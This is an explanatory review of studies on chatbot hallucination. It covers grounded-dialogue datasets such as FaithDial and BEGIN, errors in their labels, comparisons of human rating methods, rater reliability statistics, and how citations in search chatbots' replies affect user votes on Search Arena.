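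The researchers suggest several causes for amplification but didn't test them. In training, a model predicts each word from the human-written words before it, but in use it continues from its own. Once GPT-2 has written that it is in school, it becomes likely to invent more biographical details. The sampling method may also contribute. These models drew each word at random from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities added up to at least 60%, so they could pick an unsupported word even when a supported one was more likely.

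### How CTRL became uncooperative

Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, designed CTRL to learn from the wizards' replies without copying their habits. Software first tags each human reply in three ways:

- **Voice:** whether it uses first-person words such as "I", as 44% of the training replies do.
- **Word overlap:** whether a high, medium or low share of its words appear in the passage.
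- **Entailment:** whether a separate language model judges that the passage supports it.

The tags then go into the model's input, and training minimizes

L = −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(y<sub>i</sub> | y<sub>1:i−1</sub>, x, e, c)

where y<sub>i</sub> is the i-th of the n tokens in the human reply, x is the conversation, e is the passage and c is the set of tags. The loss L falls as the model gives the human reply a higher probability. Because chatty replies always come with tags that mark them as chatty, the model can learn to write them only when it sees those tags. In use, the system always sets the tags to no first person, high overlap and entailment.

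None of the tags concerns whether the reply responds to the other speaker. In an example from Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, one speaker says they have no sense of balance and find even a bicycle hard to ride. The tagged GPT-2 replies, almost word for word from its passage, that people have also used unicycles for activities similar to mountain biking. Copying doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When a user asked whether George Foreman had invented the grill that bears his name, the passage credited the concept to Michael Boehm, but the model replied, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois".

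The CTRL tags cut GPT-2's hallucination rate on *Wizard of Wikipedia* by 45 points, but the share of replies that were both supported and cooperative rose only from 11.7% to 19.5%, compared with 24.1% for the human wizards. On hallucination rate alone, CTRL would have looked much better than the humans.

CTRL's developers found a much smaller trade-off. They applied the tags to T5 and had three raters score 100 replies per version from 1 to 5. Faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64, while relevance fell from 4.84 to 4.66. Dziri and colleagues had to rebuild CTRL because the original code was not public, and they used GPT-2, which may account for some of the difference.

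CTRL also hallucinated less in a larger set of ratings. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) presented BEGIN, a collection of 12,288 model-written replies whose labeling scheme was used in the audit. Raters found unsupported content in about 70% of all replies, but in only 30.8% of those from a T5 version of CTRL. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.7.

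BEGIN's final version has three labels: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. In a pilot, the researchers tried to separate added claims, contradictions and off-topic statements, but the boundaries were too hard to define. They kept "generic" separate because admitting ignorance is better than misleading someone. BEGIN has no label for uncooperative replies, so a model that recited its passage at every turn would get a perfect score.

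### Whether an opinion is a hallucination

Treating a remark about a favorite Harry Potter story as the same kind of error as a wrong date seems harsh, because people share opinions when they chat and the wizards had been told to make the knowledge fun. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested automated checks on 900 answers to single questions. Checks that required the reference text to support every claim mostly erred by flagging answers that a human had accepted as correct. The researchers still consider that standard appropriate when a system's job is to stick to a source.

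In *Rome was built in 1776*, Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, gave it the wizard's passage and collected 1,000 replies. Three in-house raters first set aside 41.6% of these, mostly because they expressed opinions, such as a fondness for chili cheese fries, or otherwise contained nothing to verify. They judged 82 of the remaining 584 inconsistent with the passage, with inter-rater agreement (alpha) of 0.80. That is about 8% of all the replies, a tenth of the rate that Dziri and colleagues reported for GPT-2.

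Opinions explain only part of this gap. Even if Dziri and colleagues' raters had called all of that 41.6% hallucinated, they would have had to flag roughly another 40% of replies to reach 81.2%. Santhanam and colleagues counted a reply as consistent if it averaged at least half marks, and they asked about added information in a separate question. In a related test, crowdworkers said that 17% to 22% of the small model's verifiable replies added information. This rose to between 31% and 43% when the model got a passage from the dense retriever instead of the wizard's own. Having the right document evidently helps, although these workers agreed poorly (alpha 0.21) and judged only about 50 replies per setting.

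A chatbot's disclosures also differ from a person's because it has no personal life to describe. In *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022), crowdworkers judged that a machine could not truthfully say about 14% of roughly 100 wizard replies. Disclosure accounts for roughly 32% of wizard replies (half of the 62.0% total), so perhaps fewer than half of the wizards' disclosures would be untrue if a machine made them.

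*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) tells raters to ignore opinions in a reply that also uses the passage, but to mark a reply as hallucinated if it contains only opinion. Under this rule, raters can accept small talk and still flag a chatbot that ignores its document. However, they would also accept a reply in which a chatbot falsely claims to love surfing and then describes the sport accurately. A better rule would count invented experiences as false claims but not count expressions of taste or agreement. The objection therefore weakens the 62.0% and 81.2% rates as measures of misinformation, but GPT-2 still made little use of the passages it had.

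### Rewriting the wizards' replies

If models learn to hallucinate from their training conversations, rewriting those conversations should reduce hallucination. For *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), ten trained crowdworkers revised 5,649 conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, and a linguistics student checked samples of their work every day. In the project's audit of the original replies, 71.4% were hallucinated, which is between the two rates given earlier.

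The workers followed different rules for different replies:

- If a reply contained unsupported material, they replaced it with a paraphrase of the passage. They could not copy whole segments.
- If the passage didn't answer the apprentice's question, they had the wizard admit this and offer something from the passage instead.
- If a reply was generic, they added information from the passage.
- If a reply was uncooperative, they made it respond to the apprentice without going beyond the passage.

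In one conversation, an apprentice who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard claims to love it, but the edited wizard explains that it is a bot and can't surf, sympathizes about the sharks and describes what surfers do. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They also changed 28.1% of the apprentices' messages, mostly because the messages no longer made sense after a wizard's reply was edited. Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies, and a majority rated 94.4% of them faithful to the passage.

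To test the effect on models, the researchers trained T5 on edited or unedited conversations and always gave it the right passage. Three raters judged 200 replies from each version using a two-stage procedure like that of Attributable to Identified Sources, then scored faithful replies for engagingness from 1 to 4. In the table, "unedited" training means *Wizard of Wikipedia* for the first two rows and the collection's own conversations for the other two.

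| Test conversations | Hallucinated, unedited training | Hallucinated, FaithDial training | Engagingness, unedited training | Engagingness, FaithDial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8% | 23.2% | 1.72 | 2.33 |
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 48.0% | 24.2% | 1.39 | 2.78 |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 48.4% | 1.57 | 2.14 |
| TopicalChat | 71.4% | 41.0% | 2.56 | 2.20 |

Training on cleaner data reduced hallucination. Each drop was at least four standard errors, and the improvement carried over to datasets that the workers had never edited. The models improved even though FaithDial's training set is much smaller than the original.

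The engagingness scores are harder to interpret because raters scored only faithful replies, which made up about 42% of replies from the model trained on unedited data in the first row and about 75% of those from the model trained on FaithDial. A lively personal anecdote counted as a hallucination, so it got no engagingness score. The ratings suggest that, among replies that stick to the passage, FaithDial's style is usually more engaging, though not on TopicalChat. They don't show whether people would prefer talking to the model trained on FaithDial, which would require scores for every reply or for whole conversations.

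After training on FaithDial, T5 still hallucinated in 23.2% of its replies, about four times the 5.6% that raters had found in the edited human replies. Training on mostly faithful data therefore didn't prevent amplification. An automatic detector trained partly on FaithDial's edited replies flagged only 4.3% of this model's output, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the model rarely hallucinated.

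Adding CTRL's tags to FaithDial training lowered the hallucination rate only slightly, to 20.8%, and reduced cooperativeness from 3.63 to 2.55 out of 4. When T5 was trained on unedited dialogues, the tags lowered its cooperativeness by a full point, so the drop that Dziri and colleagues found was not limited to GPT-2.

A different method, InfoNCE, did better on both measures. It trains the model to tell a faithful reply from up to eight hallucinated ones by minimizing

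L = −log [exp(c · x<sup>+</sup>) / Σ<sub>x′</sub> exp(c · x′)]

where c is a vector for the conversation and passage, x<sup>+</sup> is the vector of the faithful reply, and the sum covers all the candidate replies. The loss falls when the faithful reply matches c better than the others do. This model hallucinated in 19.9% of its replies and scored 3.79 for cooperativeness. The paper marks its hallucination rate as significantly lower than plain T5's 23.2%, but with 200 replies each, the difference is less than one standard error if the replies are independent.

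### Mistakes in the labels

Later researchers have found many questionable labels in these datasets. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had several language models judge whether the passage supported each of 160 replies from BEGIN. The models disagreed with the original label on 34.4% of the replies. Two of the researchers then checked those replies without seeing either verdict, and concluded that 21.2% of the 160 labels were wrong. For example, the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" had been labeled unsupported, although the passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee that year. The true error rate could be higher, because the researchers didn't check replies on which the models agreed with the label.

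In *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), three linguistics undergraduates relabeled 227 replies from BEGIN, FaithDial and two other datasets, judging each claim separately. Their agreement with one another (alpha) was 0.83. They disagreed with the original labels on 60 replies (26.4%), and 52 of those had been marked as supported but contained unverifiable content. Of the 52, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims and 18 contained only subjective or uncertain statements. Judging claims one by one may have made the students more careful, but their instructions also differed from the original ones, which may explain some of the disagreements. The sample included only 20 conversations from FaithDial, too few to estimate how many of its labels are wrong.

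The students' labels also show that a claim's lack of support is weak evidence that it is false. Of 888 claims, 418 were supported, 213 lacked evidence, 227 were subjective and 22 were expressions of uncertainty or refusals to answer. The sources contradicted only eight, even though the researchers had deliberately included conversations likely to contain contradictions. Some of the 213 claims without evidence may also have been false, but nobody checked them against other sources.

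Raters who judge a reply only by its passage can also penalize a chatbot for repeating a fact from earlier in the conversation. In one FaithDial conversation, the wizard mentions that people called Elvis the king of rock and roll, and later compares him with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. By then the passage covers only Jackson, so the claim about Elvis is unsupported unless the rater may also use the earlier message. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) uses FaithDial with a language model as the judge, which is instructed to accept facts from earlier in the conversation and filler with no factual content. Its hallucination rates are therefore not comparable with the 2022 rates, even though both come from the same dataset.

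## How far rating methods agree and what they can detect

Some of the studies so far had people judge single replies, while others had them score whole conversations or choose between two answers. Two research teams have compared such methods directly. One found that trained raters' yes-or-no labels for specific faults revealed more differences between chatbots than their general scores from 1 to 5. The other found that the best method depended on the chatbots being compared. Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, so they need good evidence as well as a good method to find false claims.

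### Four methods on the same conversations

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations on any topic they liked, 100 with each of four chatbots. Each conversation had about 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot. One chatbot was BART-FiD-RAG, the retrieval model with the lowest rate of false claims in the 2021 study. The others were BlenderBot 2; a version of the first BlenderBot that picks the least self-contradictory of its draft replies; and Emora, which had the highest score ever in a chatbot competition run by Amazon.

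Two other chatbots failed a pilot because they couldn't sustain a conversation. One of them, trained to give empathetic replies, answered "So, what do you do for work?" with "I am sure you will do great!" Students in the pilot rated BART-FiD-RAG's quality 3.5 out of 5 on average, below the two BlenderBots at 4.1 and 3.8.

People who had not taken part in the chats then rated them by four methods.

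| Method | What the rater does | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation score | Scores a whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | 2.8 |
| Side-by-side choice | Compares two conversations and picks the better one on each of the same qualities | 4.4 |
| Reply score | Scores every chatbot reply in a conversation from 1 to 5 on the same qualities | 19.9 |
| Behavior labels (ABC-Eval) | Marks whether every chatbot reply shows each of 16 behaviors | 25.6 |

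The eight qualities include consistency, engagingness, informativeness and overall quality. The behaviors are narrower. *Fact usage* means a reply accurately uses encyclopedic or expert knowledge, and *fact contradiction* means it gets such knowledge wrong. *Self-contradiction* means a reply conflicts with something the chatbot wrote earlier. In one pilot chat, BlenderBot 2 told a churchgoer that it hadn't been to church in a long time, then said in its next message that it had probably never been to a service. A rater must read both messages to apply the label, because neither looks wrong by itself.

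### Choosing and training the raters

Finch and colleagues gave each of three groups of raters five conversations to label in full. After two weeks, only the workers from SurgeHQ, an annotation company, had finished. Few students took part, and few workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed the training. SurgeHQ's workers earned about $20 an hour, twice as much as the others, which may explain part of the difference. A SurgeHQ employee had also picked the 125 workers for their good records on earlier projects.

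Before each task, workers labeled three practice conversations. After each one, they saw which of their answers differed from the researchers' and why. The third conversation served as a test, which workers passed if they made fewer than three mistakes, or fewer than two for the tasks about offensive and unintelligible replies.

Smaller tasks also seem to have improved agreement. In the first pilot, raters handled up to nine labels at a time, and alpha was only 0.18. When the researchers limited each task to four labels, alpha among raters with a graduate-level education rose from 0.39 to 0.50. These pilots covered only two to six conversations, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Still, crowdworkers in the live-chat studies of web search had to judge four qualities at once while writing their own messages, which probably made their ratings somewhat less accurate.

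In the main study, two workers independently rated 100 of the conversations. They agreed more on most of the behavior labels than on most of the scores or side-by-side choices, probably because a label leaves less to interpret. A rater labeling self-contradictions only has to notice the remark about church, but one scoring consistency from 1 to 5 must also decide how much it should lower the score.

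### Which chatbots the raters could tell apart

Finch and colleagues compared four chatbots, using 32 conversations with each, and counted how many of the six possible pairs differed significantly (p < 0.05) on each measure.

| Subject | Behavior label | Reply score | Conversation score | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 (self-contradiction) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Engagingness | No label | 3 | 2 | 1 |
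| Correct information | 5 (fact usage) | 4 (informativeness) | 2 (informativeness) | 1 (informativeness) |
| False information | 6 (fact contradiction) | Not scored | Not scored | Not compared |

The labels did best, though partly because they supply more data. Thirty-two conversations contain about 480 chatbot replies, or about 15 labels for every conversation score. The statistical test treats all 480 labels as independent. If labels within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the 480 contain only about as much information as 200 independent labels. The result for fact contradiction is somewhat fragile, since only four pairs still differed at the stricter threshold of p < 0.01, while the count for self-contradiction stayed at five.

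Labels and reply scores make a fairer comparison because both cover every reply. Five pairs of chatbots differed in how often they were labelled as contradicting themselves, but only two pairs differed in their consistency scores. Only one pair differed in how often the chatbots were labelled as contradicting the user. The researchers point out that the four chatbots may be similar in this respect, in which case no method could have separated them.

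### The retrieval model in open conversation

Raters judged nearly 90% of BART-FiD-RAG's replies relevant, about the same share as for BlenderBot 2. The 2021 study had tested BART-FiD-RAG only one reply at a time, so this result is evidence that it could also stay on topic in a long conversation.

BlenderBot 2 used facts correctly in about 20% of its replies and incorrectly in less than 1%. BART-FiD-RAG's error rate was almost certainly higher, because the rates differed significantly between every pair of the four chatbots and the paper singles out BlenderBot 2's as remarkably low. With about 480 replies per chatbot, the rates could all differ significantly only if the highest was about 5% or more.

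BlenderBot 2 achieved its low rate without searching the web, because Finch and colleagues had turned off its search function, which made replies too slow. This doesn't show that retrieval is useless, because BlenderBot 2 has about 3 billion weights, compared with BART-Large's 400 million, and learned from different conversations. BART-FiD-RAG may also have tried to state more facts, because its training conversations were about conveying encyclopedic facts.

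The rate of less than 1% also reflects a narrow definition, since fact contradiction covers only encyclopedic or expert knowledge. A separate label, *commonsense contradiction*, covers replies that misunderstand or contradict common knowledge, and raters applied it to about 15–20% of the chatbots' replies. Raters asked a single question about false statements might well count many of these replies as hallucinations. Claims about the chatbot's own life, such as when it last went to church, have another label and don't count as factual errors.

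Time limited the checking too. The researchers paid $1.96 per conversation for the factuality task, more than for any other task. At $20 an hour, that allows nearly six minutes, or about 23 seconds per reply. In that time, a worker could look up a few doubtful claims but not all of them.

The students who had chatted with the chatbots also scored the overall quality of each conversation. Finch and colleagues tested how well the outside raters' judgments predicted these scores. Relevance, consistency and emotional understanding were substantially related to quality, and commonsense contradictions were among the strongest predictors. Fact usage and fact contradiction were poor predictors of quality.

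Users may still care about false facts. If 1% of a chatbot's replies contain a factual error, only about 14% of its 15-reply conversations will contain one, so such errors can't explain much of the variation in quality. Students who didn't notice an error also had no reason to lower their score. Either way, a good overall quality score is weak evidence that a chatbot's facts are right.

### Five methods for crowdworkers

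Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods using ordinary crowdworkers and versions of the first BlenderBot. They set the standard version, with about 3 billion weights, against three others:

- the same model without its minimum reply length, which gave shorter replies
- a much smaller model, with 90 million weights
- a model of the same size that had learned from Reddit but had no further training on conversations

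Workers said which chatbot they would prefer to talk to, which seemed more human and which was more interesting. The researchers expected the standard version to win each time, so they took a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. The table gives the standard version's win rates, averaged over the three questions.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against Reddit-only model |
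|---|---|---|---|
| Worker chats with one chatbot and marks each reply | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Worker chats with one chatbot and scores it from 1 to 5 at the end | 61% | 63% | 71% |
| Worker picks one of two chatbots' replies at every turn | 79% | 53% | 90% |
| Worker reads two saved chats with people and picks a chatbot | 80% | 59% | 61% |
| Worker reads two chats that chatbots held with themselves and picks one | 79% | 56% | 64% |

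Workers readily noticed differences in length when they saw both chatbots side by side. The Reddit-only model often wrote things that made little sense in context, and workers noticed this most when they had to choose a reply in the middle of their own conversation. The difference between chatbots of different sizes was subtle and showed up best in scores for the whole conversation.

Smith and colleagues used a favorable way of counting for the figures in the first and third rows. They left out the opening replies, which were mostly greetings, and counted which chatbot won more of the remaining ones in each conversation. This magnifies a small advantage. Workers preferred the standard version's reply to the shorter one 63% of the time, but by this count the standard version won 74% of the conversations.

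Even with that help, marking one chatbot's replies was among the weakest methods in every comparison. The live-chat studies of web search used the same basic design, which may partly explain why they found no clear difference in factual errors. But Smith and colleagues never asked workers whether a reply was true, so the method might still be good at detecting false claims even though it is poor at detecting which chatbot people prefer.

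They also found that ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were online, so they tested all four chatbots at the same time. Differences between days could help explain why BlenderBot 1's rate of incorrect replies fell from 9.1% to 5.1% between two rounds of live chats held months apart. Final scores also followed workers' opinions of the last few replies more closely than their opinions of earlier ones, so a false claim near the start of a chat might have little effect on the score.

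The methods also required different amounts of work. For each pair of chatbots and each question, workers spent an average of 5.7 hours choosing between replies or 6.0 hours choosing between conversations. The two single-chatbot methods together took 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions at once. In total, workers spent about 52 hours choosing between replies, 54 choosing between conversations and 18 on the single-chatbot methods. The researchers separately estimated the minimum time needed for a significant result, which was generally shorter where the win rate was higher.

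### How many ratings a comparison needs

Sensitivity is a method's ability to detect a real difference with a given number of ratings. If the standard BlenderBot wins 55% of choices under one method and 90% under another, the first method needs about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of showing that the win rate differs from 50%, while the second needs about 10.

A comparison of hallucination rates works similarly. If raters flag a share p<sub>1</sub> of one chatbot's replies and p<sub>2</sub> of another's, the number of replies needed from each is roughly

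n = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The squared difference in the denominator has the largest effect on how many replies are needed. Telling 60% from 30% takes about 40 replies per chatbot, while telling 10% from 5% takes about 430.

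Raters' mistakes shrink the difference a study observes between two chatbots, which makes it harder to detect. Suppose 40% of one chatbot's replies and 20% of another's really contain a false claim. The last column of the table shows how closely two raters of the first chatbot would agree if they made mistakes independently.

| Quality of the raters | Rates they report | Replies needed per chatbot | Kappa |
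|---|---|---|---|
| They make no mistakes | 40% and 20% | 80 | 1 |
| They miss half of the false replies | 20% and 10% | 200 | 0.38 |
| They also flag a tenth of the other replies | 26% and 18% | 420 | 0.20 |

Collecting more replies can only partly make up for careless raters. With enough replies, the raters in the bottom row would correctly identify the worse chatbot, but they would still report a gap of 8 points instead of 20, however many they judged.

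### Averaging several raters

Raters also differ in how strict they are. A lenient rater might give two conversations 5 and 4, while a strict one gives them 3 and 2. Their scores never match, but both raters prefer the first conversation, which averages 4 while the second averages 3. If the strict rater had seen only the first conversation and the lenient rater only the second, the scores would be 3 and 4, and the worse conversation would score higher.

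Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, measured how much such differences matter. They recruited 124 crowdworkers to rate 200 written conversations in which one person recommends films to another. About five workers rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities, including accuracy, satisfaction and humanness. The researchers modeled the score that rater j gives conversation i as

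y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here μ is the overall average, u<sub>i</sub> is how far the conversation is above or below that average, v<sub>j</sub> is the rater's leniency, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is everything else. Each of the last three terms has a variance, written σ<sup>2</sup>, that measures how much it varies. The reliability of an average over k raters is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between conversations:

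R<sub>k</sub> = σ<sub>u</sub><sup>2</sup> / [σ<sub>u</sub><sup>2</sup> + (σ<sub>v</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>ε</sub><sup>2</sup>) / k]

Suppose the variances are 3 for conversations, 2 for leniency and 5 for everything else. One rater's score then has a reliability of 3 / (3 + 2 + 5), or 0.30. Averaging five raters' scores raises the reliability to 3 / (3 + 7/5), or 0.68. Müller and colleagues found nearly the same values for accuracy, with a reliability of 0.30 for one rater and 0.69 for about five. For humanness, reliability rose from 0.12 to 0.41. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, a study would need about seven raters for accuracy and 22 for humanness.

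The low reliability for humanness may be due more to the conversations than to the raters, since both speakers were always human and there was little real difference to detect. A study of chatbots with very different styles might find higher reliability. "Accuracy" in this study refers to the film recommendations, not to whether statements are true.

The researchers also fitted a simpler model without the leniency term. In that model, the reliability of a single rater was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute this to differences in raters' strictness, which obscure differences between conversations, and conclude that the latter can be detected only when the model accounts for strictness.

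That explanation is doubtful. The fuller model also counts leniency as noise, since σ<sub>v</sub><sup>2</sup> is in the denominator, so adding the term should not by itself raise reliability from 0 to 0.30. Krippendorff's alpha is also inconsistent with zero reliability, since it ranged from 0.14 to 0.28 even though it falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another. The zeros therefore look more like a fault in fitting the simpler model than an accurate measure of the raters' reliability. A single score in this study was unreliable but contained some information.

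Müller and colleagues recommend having several raters for each conversation, which suits a study that needs a dependable score for every conversation, for example to test an automatic rater. For comparing two chatbots, it is usually better to spread the same number of ratings over more conversations. With the variances above and a different rater each time, 500 ratings of 100 conversations give a standard error about 50% larger than 500 ratings of 500 conversations, though someone has to hold the extra 400 conversations. A few conversations still need two raters so that agreement can be measured.

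### When raters agree and are wrong

Averaging removes only the mistakes that raters make independently. If each of three raters catches 80% of false replies, a majority vote catches 90%. But if each catches only 40%, because the errors are hard to spot without a source, a majority of three catches 35% and a majority of five catches 32%, so adding raters makes the result worse. Counting a reply as false if *any* of the three flags it would catch 78%, but would also produce more false alarms.

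Raters may also make the same mistakes. If two raters miss the same half of the false replies, kappa is 1, even though they report only half the true rate.

Verified answers help with both problems. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in answers to Arabic questions. For one of its datasets, two annotators compared answers from 17 language models with verified answers and supporting evidence. Their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. In one example, a model was asked when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University and answered 1945. The year is right, but he graduated from the University of Damascus. An annotator who looked up only the date would probably have accepted the model's answer, whereas the verified answer makes the false premise obvious.

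These annotators had an easier task than raters of conversations because each question had a known answer and there was no small talk to classify. The questions had also been selected for their tendency to make models hallucinate, so false answers were probably common enough to avoid the problem that rare labels cause for kappa. The annotators counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, and as an ordinary error if the model hedged. Their near-perfect agreement shows that people can apply such a rule consistently, but a study with a different rule would report a different hallucination rate.

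Agreement was a little lower in the competition's other dataset, where kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated. It fell to 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type. Even with verified answers, annotators find it easier to recognize an error than to classify it.

Some teams use agreement to select their raters. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, removed crowdworkers whose kappa with the others was below 0.2. The remaining workers had a median kappa of 0.63 when rating the overall quality of replies to Twitter conversations. This filter removes people who click at random, but it would also remove a worker who kept noticing errors that everyone else missed. Finch and colleagues' practice test handles this better because it compares workers with prepared answers, though the researchers must have labeled the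 practice conversations correctly.

Many judgments about conversation have no undisputed answer to compare ratings with. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, tested whether ChatGPT could replace human raters on 1,634 chatbot replies that two people had labeled. ChatGPT fell short of the human raters. But the researchers, who note that such judgments aren't purely objective, did not settle the cases where the two people disagreed, so the comparison can't show which of them was right in those cases, or whether ChatGPT was.

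### How reliable the four qualities are

Consistency ratings are the easiest to improve by asking a narrower question. A broad consistency score combines nonsense, repetition and contradiction, and one chatbot may do better than another on some of these and worse on others. Raters who look only for self-contradictions can distinguish chatbots well if they read the whole conversation.

Agreement and correctness are harder to separate for engagingness, because a reply can bore one reader and interest another without either being wrong. More raters give a better estimate of the average reader's opinion, but they can't resolve disagreements about taste. In Finch and colleagues' study, judgments of engagingness distinguished at most three of the six pairs, so a study that finds no loss of engagingness may have had too few ratings to detect one.

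Ratings of knowledgeability depend heavily on how the question is worded. Lowe and colleagues asked 18 crowdworkers how specific a reply was to its context and got a kappa of 0.12. In a second trial, they asked how common the reply was and gave clearer examples, and kappa rose to 0.31. Both are far below the 0.63 for overall quality, although that figure excludes workers the researchers had removed. A narrow question about whether a reply uses a fact correctly seems to work better, since five of the six pairs of chatbots differed on it.

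Hallucination ratings can be either the most or the least reliable of the four. Raters with verified answers agree almost perfectly on which claims are false, and trained raters with a source passage also agree well on which are unsupported. Raters without evidence may agree because they all missed the same error. In an open conversation, someone first has to find the facts needed to check each claim, and the high kappas for Arabic questions don't measure how reliably people do that.

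## Whether citations and confident wording sway raters

A chatbot that searches the web can add links, exact dates and figures to its replies, which make them look reliable whether or not they are. If that appearance sways raters, retrieval can raise ratings without reducing false or unsupported claims. In a large 2025 study, people tended to prefer replies with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. The study can't prove that citations caused the preference, but experiments that add links to otherwise identical text suggest that links raise trust a little.

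### Votes between two searching chatbots

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where users typed a question and got replies from two anonymous chatbots side by side. Nearly all the chatbots could search the web, and their replies contained clickable citations. Users could vote for either reply, declare a tie or mark both as bad. In seven weeks, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked for a specific fact, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions.

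The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength θ and estimates the probability that users prefer chatbot A's reply to chatbot B's. With a feature such as the number of citations added, it takes the form

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub> + β(x<sub>A</sub> − x<sub>B</sub>)]))

where x<sub>A</sub> − x<sub>B</sub> is the difference in the feature between the two replies, on a normalized scale. A positive β means that users tend to choose the reply with more of the feature, after allowing for the general strength of each chatbot.

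If two chatbots are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in the number of citations raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55% (β = 0.209). Citations are measured on a normalized scale, so one unit is not the same as one extra citation. A one-unit advantage in length raises the chance to 58% (β = 0.334). Longer replies have room for more citations, and the estimate for citations doesn't appear to adjust for length, so part of the 5-point advantage may come from length.

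Chatbots that cited more sources didn't always get more votes. Those that reasoned step by step before replying tended to cite fewer sources than similar chatbots that didn't, yet they generally won more often. Citing Wikipedia was associated with slightly fewer votes (β = −0.071). The researchers suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or, as in one example about sports news, out of date.

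### Citations that do not support the claim

The researchers also tested whether support from the cited pages affected raters' choices. They downloaded the pages cited in about 780 conversations and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each page as supporting the claim it was cited for, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. They then added the count of each label to the Bradley-Terry model.

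Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so a one-unit advantage in either raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

The votes are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. Detailed replies tend to have more citations of both kinds, so a preference for detail could produce two similar coefficients even if irrelevant citations put some users off. The "irrelevant" label also covered some claims that departed only subtly from their source, because there was no label for partial support. A language model assigned the labels, and people checked only a subset of them.

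These votes are a poor guide to factual accuracy. The researchers gave ten of the chatbots 500 short factual questions, and all of them answered between 89% and 93% correctly, but their win rates on the website ranged from 29% to 67%. The search version of GPT-4o mini won least often but got 91.2% of the questions right, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro (90.6%), which won most often. Users mostly asked for things other than short facts, so they weren't necessarily wrong to prefer Gemini.

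Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, more than the 50% expected by chance.

### Search with citations shown and hidden

Miroyan and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without search in two settings. On the search website, it competed against chatbots that could search and show citations. On a general chat website, it competed only against the same model with search, and the researchers hid the citations.

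| Setting | Preferred search | Preferred no search | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search website, citations shown | 126 | 90 | 99 |
| General website, citations hidden | 143 | 156 | 245 |

Excluding ties, search won 58% of the votes when citations were visible and 48% when they were hidden. The 58% result is significant, while the 48% result is well within chance. The paper's p-value of 0.009 for the 58% result matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.017.

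The 10-point difference may have causes other than the citations, because the two websites also had different questions and only the general one compared a model with itself. A search website attracts questions about recent events, for which search really is more useful.

The better evidence comes from factual questions on the general website, where users preferred the searching version (p = 0.012) even though they couldn't see any citations. Search must therefore have improved something in the text itself, possibly its accuracy or its level of detail. The researchers suggest that searching produces more exact dates, names and statistics, which can impress a user who can't tell whether they are right.

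### An early audit of citations

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to four search engines that wrote their own answers. Thirty-four trained crowdworkers rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5, and then compared each sentence with the pages it cited. For the comparison, they used the "according to the source" test from Attributable to Identified Sources.

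| Search engine | Usefulness | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
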